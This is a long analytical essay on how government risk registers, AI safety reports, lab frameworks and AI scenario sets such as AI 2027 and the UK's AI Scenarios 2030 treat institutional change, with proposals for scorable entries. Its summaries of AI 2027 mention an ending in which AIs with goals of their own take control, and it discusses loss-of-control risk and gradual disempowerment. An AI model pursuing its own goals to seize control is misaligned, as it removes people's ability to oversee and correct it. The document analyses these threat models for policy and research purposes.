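Governments and companies now record many of their worries about AI in risk registers, which list possible harms, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a response for each. Writing a register is a narrower job than the Office of Technology Assessment had, because registers cover what could go wrong and who would deal with it. But it still requires deciding which changes in society deserve attention. Past forecasters usually named the right institution but got the direction and date of the change wrong, so it is worth checking whether a register entry names an institution, a mechanism, a direction and a date.

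### How a register entry works

The British government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a classified assessment of the country's most serious risks. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance of it happening in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. Each estimate falls into one of five bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. Officials also score the impact from 1 to 5, according to the most severe consequences for human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order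 or the environment.

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. In the scenario, half the population falls ill. No single outcome could prove this estimate wrong, but a group of such estimates can be tested. If ten independent risks all belong in the 5 to 25 per cent band, on average between 0.5 and 2.5 of them should occur in the period. Someone could check over several editions whether the risks occur at about that rate.

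Entries on AI are less complete. One comes from the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a companion document on slower dangers, published in July 2025. Another comes from the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company would handle its models' most dangerous capabilities.

| Part of the entry | Pandemic, UK register | Impacts of AI, UK chronic risks | Help with biological weapons, OpenAI |
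|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5 to 25 per cent in five years | None | None, but a threshold for what the model can do |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 | Described in words | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Owner | Department of Health and Social Care | None named | An internal safety group advises, and OpenAI's leaders decide |
| Response | National stockpiles, expert teams and a new pandemic strategy | Examples of existing programmes | Extra safeguards before release |

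A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it could give real help to someone with only basic training who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company does not have to predict whether anyone will try. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having crossed the threshold and added safeguards. Other developers did much the same that year.

### Britain's two lists

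The 2026 register contains 95 risks, of which 87 are separate and 8 are linked scenarios. According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks and removed one, the loss of Russian gas, because Britain now depends on it much less. Few of the historical assessments had a similar routine for revision. In 1985, for example, nobody revised the OTA's postal forecast to remove the parts that had already failed.

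The additions that concern institutions directly cover interference in the democratic process, serious disruption of the criminal justice system and cyber attacks on police systems. The entry on democracy comes closest to having all four elements, with an institution, a mechanism, a harmful direction and a period for its likelihood. But it describes an attack on elections, and the criminal justice entry describes a sudden strain on the courts, police and prisons. Neither describes a lasting change in how these institutions work. The register treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for instance by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people launch them.

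In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about adding scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He said the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government defines an acute risk as an event that needs an emergency response, and a chronic risk as one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. A chronic effect that never leads to an emergency therefore cannot enter the main register.

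The Chronic Risks Analysis lists 26 risks in seven themes and assesses all but end-to-end encryption, which is still under review. Officials chose the risks by consulting government and outside experts, then used published evidence and workshops about the future. Only one title, "Challenges to international institutions", refers to institutions. The introduction says the analysis is not "about predicting the future", and the OTA said much the same of its postal study.

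The entry on AI still contains several predictions about institutions. Automation could reduce income tax, because fewer people would have jobs. Disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost work. An arms race could make global agreements harder to reach. Each prediction includes a mechanism and a direction of change, but the only indication of timing is the headings "short-term" and "longer-term".

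The directions of change are also less clear than they look. A few paragraphs after the warning about income tax, the same entry lists higher tax revenues among the benefits of using AI safely. Both could be true, since company profits might grow while wages shrink, but the entry does not state which effect is expected to be larger. None of the mitigations deals with the tax base or trust in the press. They are the AI Security Institute, a health service AI laboratory and a research programme on AI and cyber security.

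The government does recommend a way for organisations to go further, a "futures wheel" that starts from a scenario and works outward through first-order effects after two to three years, second-order effects after three to five, and third-order effects after five to twenty. This is Coates's television chain with timescales added, which make the exercise more useful, but the warning about long chains still applies.

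### The MIT repository

The largest list is an academic one, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), who collected existing lists of AI risks and have kept adding to the collection. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, of which 43 came from a systematic search that returned 17,288 records and 31 from experts' suggestions. There are fewer different harms than entries, because the documents overlap and often use different names for the same thing.

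*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts its entries into 24 categories within seven domains. The definitions of two categories, on polluted information and large-scale disinformation, mention damage to "political processes". A third category, "governance failure", covers regulators who fail to keep up with AI. Others are related to institutions, such as the concentration of power among the owners of AI systems. All of these describe a direction of change and some sort of mechanism, but none gives a date. The paper also gives no likelihood or severity, and lists this as a limitation.

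Two of the team's rules tend to exclude risks to institutions from the catalogue. The team did not code entries that were too broad to classify, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". It also excluded documents about a single sector, which rules out a detailed study of what AI may do to courts or schools. These rules make sense for a general catalogue, but the best historical forecasts about institutions came from people who studied one industry closely, as LeDuc did with cable.

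Lawmakers have different priorities from researchers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a large collection of AI laws and policies against the same 24 categories. Governance failure was among the most covered, while concentration of power and economic devaluation of human work were among the least. Yet more than three-quarters of the research documents in the repository discuss the wider domain of social, economic and environmental harm. One likely reason is that a law can require a developer to fix a security flaw or keep records, but can't easily forbid it from making human work less valuable.

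### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular review of the science. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers eight risks. Four come from malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two come from malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control. The last two, to jobs and human autonomy, are "systemic", meaning that they result from widespread use across society.

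The International AI Safety Report 2026 is deliberately limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but such subjects are now left to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel. India's technology minister writes in a foreword that the report also reviews the concentration of power, but the contents page lists no section on it.

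The section on autonomy concerns individuals, such as people who lose the habit of critical thinking or come to depend on a chatbot for company. The section on jobs is closer to covering an institution, and its evidence is careful. By the end of 2025 there was no effect on total employment, but there were some signs that demand for early-career workers was falling in exposed occupations such as writing. Neither section forecasts how schools, unions, courts or tax authorities will respond, although the report, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, attributes the difficulty of forecasting AI partly to "varied institutional responses". The report therefore treats institutions as a reason for uncertainty about AI and hardly at all as something AI might change.

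Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. Their dilemma is close to Collingridge's, and they apply it mainly to the technical frontier, where scientific understanding is most limited. The historical record suggests that understanding of institutions is at least as limited.

### Rules for developers

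The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for something different: large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
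- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's appendix suggests areas to consider, including democratic processes and the concentration of power. The code therefore covers risks to institutions, but each company decides whether a particular one deserves full assessment. Unlike the other documents, the code has signatories divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of their current ones. These estimates are dated forecasts, but only of model capabilities.

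OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow change in the press or the courts would usually not qualify, because it would be neither measurable nor immediate or impossible to remedy. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to its usage policies and other rules.

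| Document | What it lists | Entries about a named institution | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2026 | 95 risks | At least three, all about attack or disruption | Two or five years |
| UK chronic risks, 2025 | 26 risks | One by its title, and parts of the AI entry | "Short-term" or "longer-term" |
| MIT repository, 2026 | 24 categories | Three | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 8 risks | One, if the labour market counts | For capabilities only |
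| EU code of practice, 2025 | 4 compulsory risks | None of the four | For capabilities only |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | 3 tracked categories | None | None |

None of these lists contains an entry that names an institution, explains how AI would change it for good, and sets a date.

### The case for acute, measurable harms

The Cabinet Office explained in an earlier edition of the register that it left out chronic risks to make the document more usable for people who plan for emergencies. This is a good reason, since a hospital manager can prepare for a week without power but can do little with a warning that trust in government may decline.

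It is also easier to hold someone responsible for a harm that can be measured. A company can test whether its model helps a novice make a weapon, and a regulator can check the test. No company controls what Parliament or the newspapers will do in response to its products, so a rule that made it responsible for how those institutions change would be hard to enforce.

A third argument is that past forecasts of institutional change often got the direction or date wrong, so acting on such forecasts can waste effort. A government that had acted on the 1982 videotex study might have prepared for the end of the two-party system. Preparing for consequences that many causes share avoids some of this problem. The British government, for example, keeps stockpiles and response teams that would help in a flood, a cyber attack or a pandemic.

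This last argument is the strongest, but it works best for emergencies. Stockpiles don't help with a shrinking tax base, and the decline of newspapers was too gradual to be an emergency at any point.

### The case that slow change is the larger gap

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the opposite case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power or any single disaster. Their argument has five main steps:

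1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in many of these roles.
3. Firms and states that use it gain an advantage, so the others feel pressure to follow.
4. People keep their formal powers, such as the vote, but lose the leverage that made governments and firms attend to them.
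5. Each system affects the others, so people who lose economic power find it harder to use politics to win it back.

Taxation shows the difference between this view and a conventional register. The Chronic Risks Analysis treats lower income tax revenue as a problem for the budget. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also weakens a government's reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and content. They compare such a government with one that lives on oil revenue and needs its citizens less.

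One objection is that the argument is a long chain, like Coates's from television to divorce. The comparison is only partly fair, because the later steps could happen by several routes, with pressure coming through jobs, the military or culture. But all the routes need the second step, and the outcome is much less likely if AI keeps depending on human work for important tasks.

Another objection is that if everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully served their interests, people could see the danger coming and vote to stop it. But each adviser might serve its owner well while competition still pushed everyone towards an outcome nobody wanted, just as each motorist benefits from driving and all of them sit in traffic. The disagreement is about whether better advice also makes it easier for people to act together. Past technologies give little reason to think it does. The experts of 2004, for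 example, were right to doubt that larger online networks would increase trust.

People can also keep political power without supplying labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians try hardest to win over. This is good evidence that votes alone carry some weight. The example is less reassuring about a society in which almost nobody's work is needed, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

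Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pose a different kind of challenge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they did not write it as a reply. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as fast as people and organisations can change, and that this leaves time to adapt. The historical cases partly support them. Schools, political parties and six-day postal delivery all outlasted forecasts that they would be transformed. But changes came quickly where someone had the authority to make them and expected to gain, which may also be true of a manager who replaces clerks with software.

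Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, as does Kapoor, and Narayanan is one of the report's senior advisers. The report therefore probably omits this dispute because it fell outside the chosen scope, rather than through oversight.

Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is likely, but if it were happening, an official who relied on these registers would have no indicator to watch.

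### How arXiv changed its rules

A smaller institution, arXiv, has already changed its rules because of AI. It is a free online server where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, partly because generative AI had made them easy to write. A broader rule followed on 1 October 2026, limiting each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI" (October 2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. It reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, according to "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap"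 (November 2026) in *Times Higher Education*.

AI made papers easier to write, so people submitted more of them, but each one still needed a moderator's attention. arXiv rationed that attention by changing its submission rules, while keeping its form and purpose. It could act quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement. The OTA's postal forecast had missed a similar effect on advertising mail.

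No register clearly anticipated the change. The MIT repository's fraud category includes "AI-facilitated plagiarism for research or education", but plagiarism is misconduct by individuals, and arXiv's problem was the volume of submissions, many of which may have been honest work. The category on the devaluation of human effort is closer, because it mentions the spread of AI-generated content and disruption to "knowledge-based industries", but its definition doesn't mention gatekeepers having too little time. The repository added a framework by Tang and colleagues on the risks of AI scientists in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). That framework covers what such systems might do in laboratories and to the outside world.

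Based on the category definitions, the fairest score is "foreseen, weakly" for the flood of material and "missed" for the new rule, though one of the 1,725 individual entries may come closer. The British register, the EU code and OpenAI's framework should get no score, because a rule at a preprint server is outside their scope.

The cap may not last, so it may not become an institutional shift. It matters as an example because many other institutions, including courts, planning offices, complaints services and public consultations, accept written submissions from anyone at little or no charge. The same mechanism could affect all of them, and a register could list it once with an indicator for each.

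### An entry that someone could score

The Chronic Risks Analysis warns that automation could "lower income tax yields as fewer people are in employment". This warning is a good candidate for rewriting because it already includes a mechanism. The version below, with an illustrative threshold and probability, could be scored in five years.

| Part | Original entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
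| Institution | Income tax | The British tax system, in particular its reliance on income tax and National Insurance from pay |
| Mechanism | Businesses automate cognitive tasks | The same, with employment falling faster in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI than in the quarter least exposed |
| Direction | Lower, with higher tax revenues listed elsewhere as a benefit | Lower as a share of all tax, whatever happens to the total |
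| Indicator | None | Taxes on pay as a share of all tax receipts, recalculated at the rates of April 2026 |
| Threshold | None | At least three percentage points below the share in 2025–26 |
| Likelihood | None | A published percentage, for example 15 |
| Owner | None | The Treasury |
| Response | None aimed at tax | If the share falls by half the threshold, the Treasury publishes options for taxing other things |
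| Review date | None | 1 December 2031, with an interim check in 2029 |

If taxes on pay supplied 50% of revenue in 2025–26, the entry's prediction would come true at a share of 47% or less in 2030–31. The three-point threshold is a judgement. Before publishing the entry, the Treasury should check that the share did not fall that far in any five-year period since 2000, because AI could not have caused a fall in those years.

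The result would then fit one of the usual scores. If the share falls past the threshold and the exposed occupations lose more jobs, the Treasury foresaw the shift. If the share falls because the population is ageing, the entry had the right outcome but the wrong cause, which is close to "right function but wrong technology". If the share has fallen by only one or two points and is still falling, the score would be wrong timing. If it is steady or rising, the score would be wrong direction. If Parliament responds with a tax that nobody had considered, the entry missed that response.

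Each change draws on an earlier failure:

- **The occupations.** Total cinema attendance could not show how much of the fall was due to television. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs helps separate AI from a recession. Officials must fix the list of occupations in advance, or they will be tempted to choose one that fits.
- **Constant tax rates.** The OTA's automobile study assumed that federal policy would stay the same. Here the calculation removes the effect of new tax rates, so a Budget can't make the entry come true by accident.
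- **The threshold.** Without one, the entry would be as hard to score as the "devastating" attack in the 2004 survey.
- **The single direction.** This avoids the two-way forecasts of the OTA's 1990 study.
- **The owner.** The Treasury can act on the entry, whereas the Sloan Commission had no power over cable's profits.
- **The interim check.** Institutional shifts have tended to arrive later than forecast. If the share has barely moved by 2031, the Treasury should extend the entry for another five years and record the first date as wrong, instead of quietly dropping it.

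The rewritten entry covers much less than the original and leaves out trust in government and the press, which is harder to measure. Officials may also prefer to track what is easy to count. A register made only of such entries would have missed the arXiv cap, since nobody was watching that number for this purpose. A few open-ended entries are still useful if someone reviews them and turns the promising ones into indicators.

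### Where the analogy with AI may fail

The lesson that institutions change later than expected comes from technologies that took decades to spread. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week by early 2026. If institutions respond as quickly, a review in 2031 would come too late, and an annual check would be safer. But fast adoption by individuals does not guarantee fast institutional change. For example, most Americans had internet access long before most of them could work from home.

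AI also differs in that it can do an institution's own work. Cars and television changed how people reached schools and political parties, but they couldn't teach a class or write a party's policy. Software that does an official's work can change an institution without a vote or a new law, and without the public noticing at first. The slow changes in the historical record were slow largely because many people had to agree to them, so they are a poor guide to cases where AI removes the need for that agreement.

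AI is also reaching many institutions at once. The OTA's critics thought it was weakest at foreseeing what happens when several changes interact, and a register that lists each risk separately has the same weakness. In the tax example, the Treasury might respond to lower receipts by cutting court staff, and the courts might then rely more on AI to clear their cases. Neither the tax entry nor an entry on the courts would include that connection unless somebody looked for it.

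## AI scenarios and forecasts: how they treat institutions

A risk register lists dangers one at a time, so its readers can easily miss how a shrinking tax base and an overloaded court affect each other. Scenario planners describe a whole future in which many things change together. Their method should therefore suit institutions, which tend to change under several pressures at once.

### How scenario planning works

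Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when Pierre Wack's team prepared the company's managers for a sharp rise in oil prices before it came. To illustrate the usual steps in scenario planning, suppose a county must decide in 2026 whether to build a secondary school that would open in 2032.

1. **Focal question.** Officials write down the decision and its date. Should the county build a school for 1,200 pupils?
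2. **Driving forces.** They list what could affect the answer, such as births, new housing, budgets and online teaching.
3. **Sorting.** The children who will start in 2032 are about five years old already, so that number is nearly fixed. Whether builders finish 3,000 planned homes, and whether many families choose online schools, are both important and uncertain.
4. **Contrasting futures.** Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, and the officials write a short account of each.
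5. **Stress test.** They try the plan in all four. The full-sized school stands half empty in one of them, while a smaller building that the county can extend does tolerably in every one.
6. **Signposts.** They choose signs that would show which future is arriving, such as homes started by 2028 and children registered for home education, and set dates to check them.

A forecaster would instead give the county a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that more than 1,000 pupils enrol in 2032, which anyone could later score against actual enrolment. The four futures need not be likely, because they are meant to expose a weak plan. They can still fail if events fall outside all of them or if the signposts prove unrelated to what happens.

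### What experiments have found

Adding detail makes a story more persuasive even though it makes the story less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and another group to estimate the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first group's question covered floods from any cause, including earthquakes.

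Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, had experts on Canada and Japan work through scenarios of those countries' futures. The exercise led them to raise the probability of so many outcomes that the total came to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the most open-minded experts.

Other studies were more favourable. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students who used several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported on field experiments with experts judging long-term transport investments. They found that scenarios had no consistent effect on the experts' confidence, but the experts came to favour more flexible investments.

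These researchers measured judgements soon after the exercise and didn't test whether the resulting plans worked better years later. Their results do suggest that planners should write several conflicting scenarios and make sure any probabilities they assign add up to 100 per cent.

### Britain's five futures

The most elaborate official set of scenarios is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. It updates scenarios made in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. For that first set, officials picked five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and had the experts vote for the five most varied and informative.

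The six uncertainties in the 2026 edition are capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Officials separated labour displacement from adoption because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs to it. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| Future | What AI can do by 2030 | Institutional changes in the story |
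|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Populist parties campaign against AI, and trust in elections falls |
| Open Frontier | The same | Western regulators have little hold over leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies agree safety standards, and public services improve greatly |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Two American firms dominate, and income from taxes on pay declines |
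| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | American firms and government merge their AI work into one partnership |

All five scenarios deliberately hold British policy fixed so that departments can test new policies against them. This leaves out the response of the government, the institution most likely to act. In Transformation Economy, for example, AI has become the decisive political issue, and half of the workers it replaces find no new job. Under those conditions, a British government would very likely pass a law about AI before 2030. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study of cars also held policy fixed and had the same drawback.

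None of the Government Office for Science's five futures combines very capable AI with slow adoption. The office generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and Take-Off and both futures in the middle group score 4 or 5 for adoption. It acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could slow the adoption of very capable AI, but only in a list of limitations. Its evidence gives that possibility some support. About one in four British firms uses AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it.

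The scenarios attach no likelihoods, and each department is asked to work out what to "measure and monitor". Several details in the stories could be used for this. Developers currently release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about three months after closed models of equal ability. In Transformation Economy the delay is about 18 months, and in Open Frontier it has narrowed greatly. A department could check the delay every quarter. Slow Burn and Open Frontier also both include a fall in the market value of AI companies in 2028. The details about institutions are much vaguer. In one story, for example, taxes on pay decline, but by no stated amount.

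The slower futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, now look less likely than they did when the scenarios came out in June 2026. In both, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights. But in September, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. This doesn't rule out either future, because a computer can check a proof, and the officials expected AI to excel wherever it can get such feedback.

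The health department has gone further than the general set of scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would deploy it, who would govern it, and whether Britain would build its own systems or buy them. Staff extended three of the five futures and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and technology companies. This is close to what Booth and Wills recommended in 1983, that assessors start from an institution's problem rather than a device.

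### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress. The scenarios draw on expert views and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of scales that rate AI against human abilities such as language, problem-solving and handling objects.

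This makes their signposts the easiest of the three sets to check, because experts can rate new systems on the same scales each year and see which trajectory fits. But they cover only what AI can do, and the authors offer them as a baseline for studying its effects. The scenarios leave out schools, courts and tax systems, so a ministry that adopts the baseline still has to assess how AI would affect those institutions.

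According to the OECD, the paper also fed into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which leaves the responses of institutions just as open.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story with two endings. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up its own research, and during 2027 the company goes from automating all coding to building superintelligence. In one ending, the race continues and AIs with goals of their own take control. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AIs safe, and a small committee ends up directing them.

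Institutions change greatly in both endings of *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, writes that AI companies come to resemble defence contractors and that most of the economy runs without human workers by about 2029 (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). In the slower ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry, to shut down the projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain (quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*). The committee in control includes both company heads and government officials, among them the president (Lawfare podcast with the co-authors).

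Nearly all of these changes involve the presidency, the armed forces and a few companies. Schools, local government and the ordinary courts play little part. Public policy varies between the story's two endings, but the authors' later forecasts of dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

Tversky and Kahneman's result is a good reason to be wary of such a vivid story. Its authors' defence is that concrete claims can be graded, and they have done the grading. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated in February that progress on their numerical predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Some results were:

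- AI scored 74.5 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, where the story had 85 per cent.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the story's leading company.

The 65 per cent is an average across categories, chosen because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. None of the graded numbers measures a change in an institution.

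FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the AI 2027 team's forecast dates for superhuman coding moved later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as the point where a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and then to November 2027 in August. By then, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace described in the AI 2027 scenario.

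Even the team's members disagree widely in their estimates. In August, Eli Lifland's middle estimate for when automated coding would arrive was January 2030, but he gave a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

These revisions go further than most past assessors did. Nobody went back to correct the 1982 forecast for the mail, for example. But the revisions only change the dates for the AI systems. No similar series tracks whether the American government is moving towards the committee described in the story.

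### The record of AI forecasts so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. His review draws largely on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events.

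| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
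| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on national output or employment by late 2026 | Most: no | No |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

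He traces his errors to two habits. He placed his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued. He also treated each point on a test as equal progress. If a system's score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20 per cent, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected the best system to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best score was 81 per cent, according to the AI Futures Project, but AI companies' revenues were about twice the forecast.

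Kahn and Wiener erred in the opposite direction in 1967 by expecting too much. The contrast is weaker evidence about forecasters' temperaments than it seems, because the forecasts differed in scope and horizon. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead at everything from hibernation to mining, and even they did well on computing. Todd's questions cover one branch of computing a year or two ahead, where Albright's advice to follow the trend would have worked. The recent forecasters mostly saw the trend but doubted that it would last.

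AI now makes forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench, its ongoing set of forecasting questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) accepts this result, although he argued a year earlier that AI could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but people and AI systems also perform similarly in the public Metaculus tournaments.

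Inexpensive, good forecasts could help a government watch hundreds of institutional signposts, which was too expensive when each question needed a team of superforecasters for weeks. But scenario planners need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make, such as what would happen if unemployment doubled or a court struck down a law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written after conversations with the institute's staff, lists these first among the remaining challenges. They are hard even to score, because there is no outcome to check when the condition isn't met.

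### Few forecasts of social effects have scores

Only the last two rows of Todd's table concern society. People used AI at work somewhat more than forecasters expected, while national output and employment barely moved, as forecasters expected. The second forecast deserves credit, because Wise found that old predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. But it was also easy to get right, because employment seldom moves far in 18 months without a recession.

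*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and judged that one had come true. That prediction was about capability, that AI would reach gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the four failures were about work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within about five years, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because the predictions were chosen for being memorable.

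The clearest forecast about an institution is still unresolved. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would launch a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that national security agencies have become more involved but that no such project exists. The forecast specifies an institution, a direction of change and a date, which is more than most historical assessors offered. The predicted change is also one that a president could make largely alone.

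Nobody seems to have published a comparable scorecard for AI forecasts about schools, courts, political parties or the press. We can therefore learn a lot from the recent record about predicting when AI will reach a given test score, but almost nothing about whether today's forecasters can predict which way an institution will change.

### The dispute over pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan believe that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their view does not depend on doubts about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay had already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they did not use "normal" to mean minor.

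The three authors use medicine as their example. An AI enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly, while a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, whatever a computer discovers. The authors think the sceptic is right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether regulators can make trials faster and keep them safe. They see institutions as a source of stability that still needs serious reform.

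In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, forecast much faster progress. It estimated that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In proportional terms, AI's part is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7 times the old pace. METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.4. Three months earlier, the team's most aggressive forecast had given less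 than a 4 per cent chance of reaching 1.7 by November. That is a reason to expect faster progress and to distrust any precise date.

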